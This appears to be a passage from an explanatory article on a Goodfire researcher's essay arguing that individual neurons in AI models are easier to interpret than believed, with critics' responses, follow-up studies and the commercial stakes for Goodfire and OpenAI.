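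He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then also "diy," and then also "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who hadn't watched the neuron grow would think these jobs were unrelated.

Ember, Goodfire's first product, depended on SAEs because researchers thought neurons were too tangled to read. If Cammarata is right, that problem hardly existed. His argument suits Silico, the product Goodfire sells now. He recommends studying the network itself and testing explanations with AI agents on a large scale, and Silico offers both neuron-level edits and an agent that runs experiments. Silico went on sale in April, six months before the essay appeared. That doesn't make the essay advertising, but Goodfire would gain if others took Cammarata's advice.

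*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of AxBench, considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, objected that the post gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

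Hilton's objection can be valid even if Cammarata's figures are correct, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them together produce a decision, such as whether to refuse a request. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues test more of it in a later paper, published in November, for example by comparing neurons with random directions and checking whether written descriptions predict when a neuron becomes active.

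Some of the best support comes from Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which counters an old objection that each layer represents concepts in its own way. When a fact was spread over many neurons, those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. This isn't a fully independent check because Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, but Anthropic itself doesn't sell tools for editing neurons.

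The essay also shows that research with no immediate customer can be worth a lot to a company. The Information reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. The argument that neurons are readable offered OpenAI some hope of explaining the summer's security breaches. OpenAI's interest also gives Goodfire a large stake in that argument being right, though researchers outside the company have only begun to check it.
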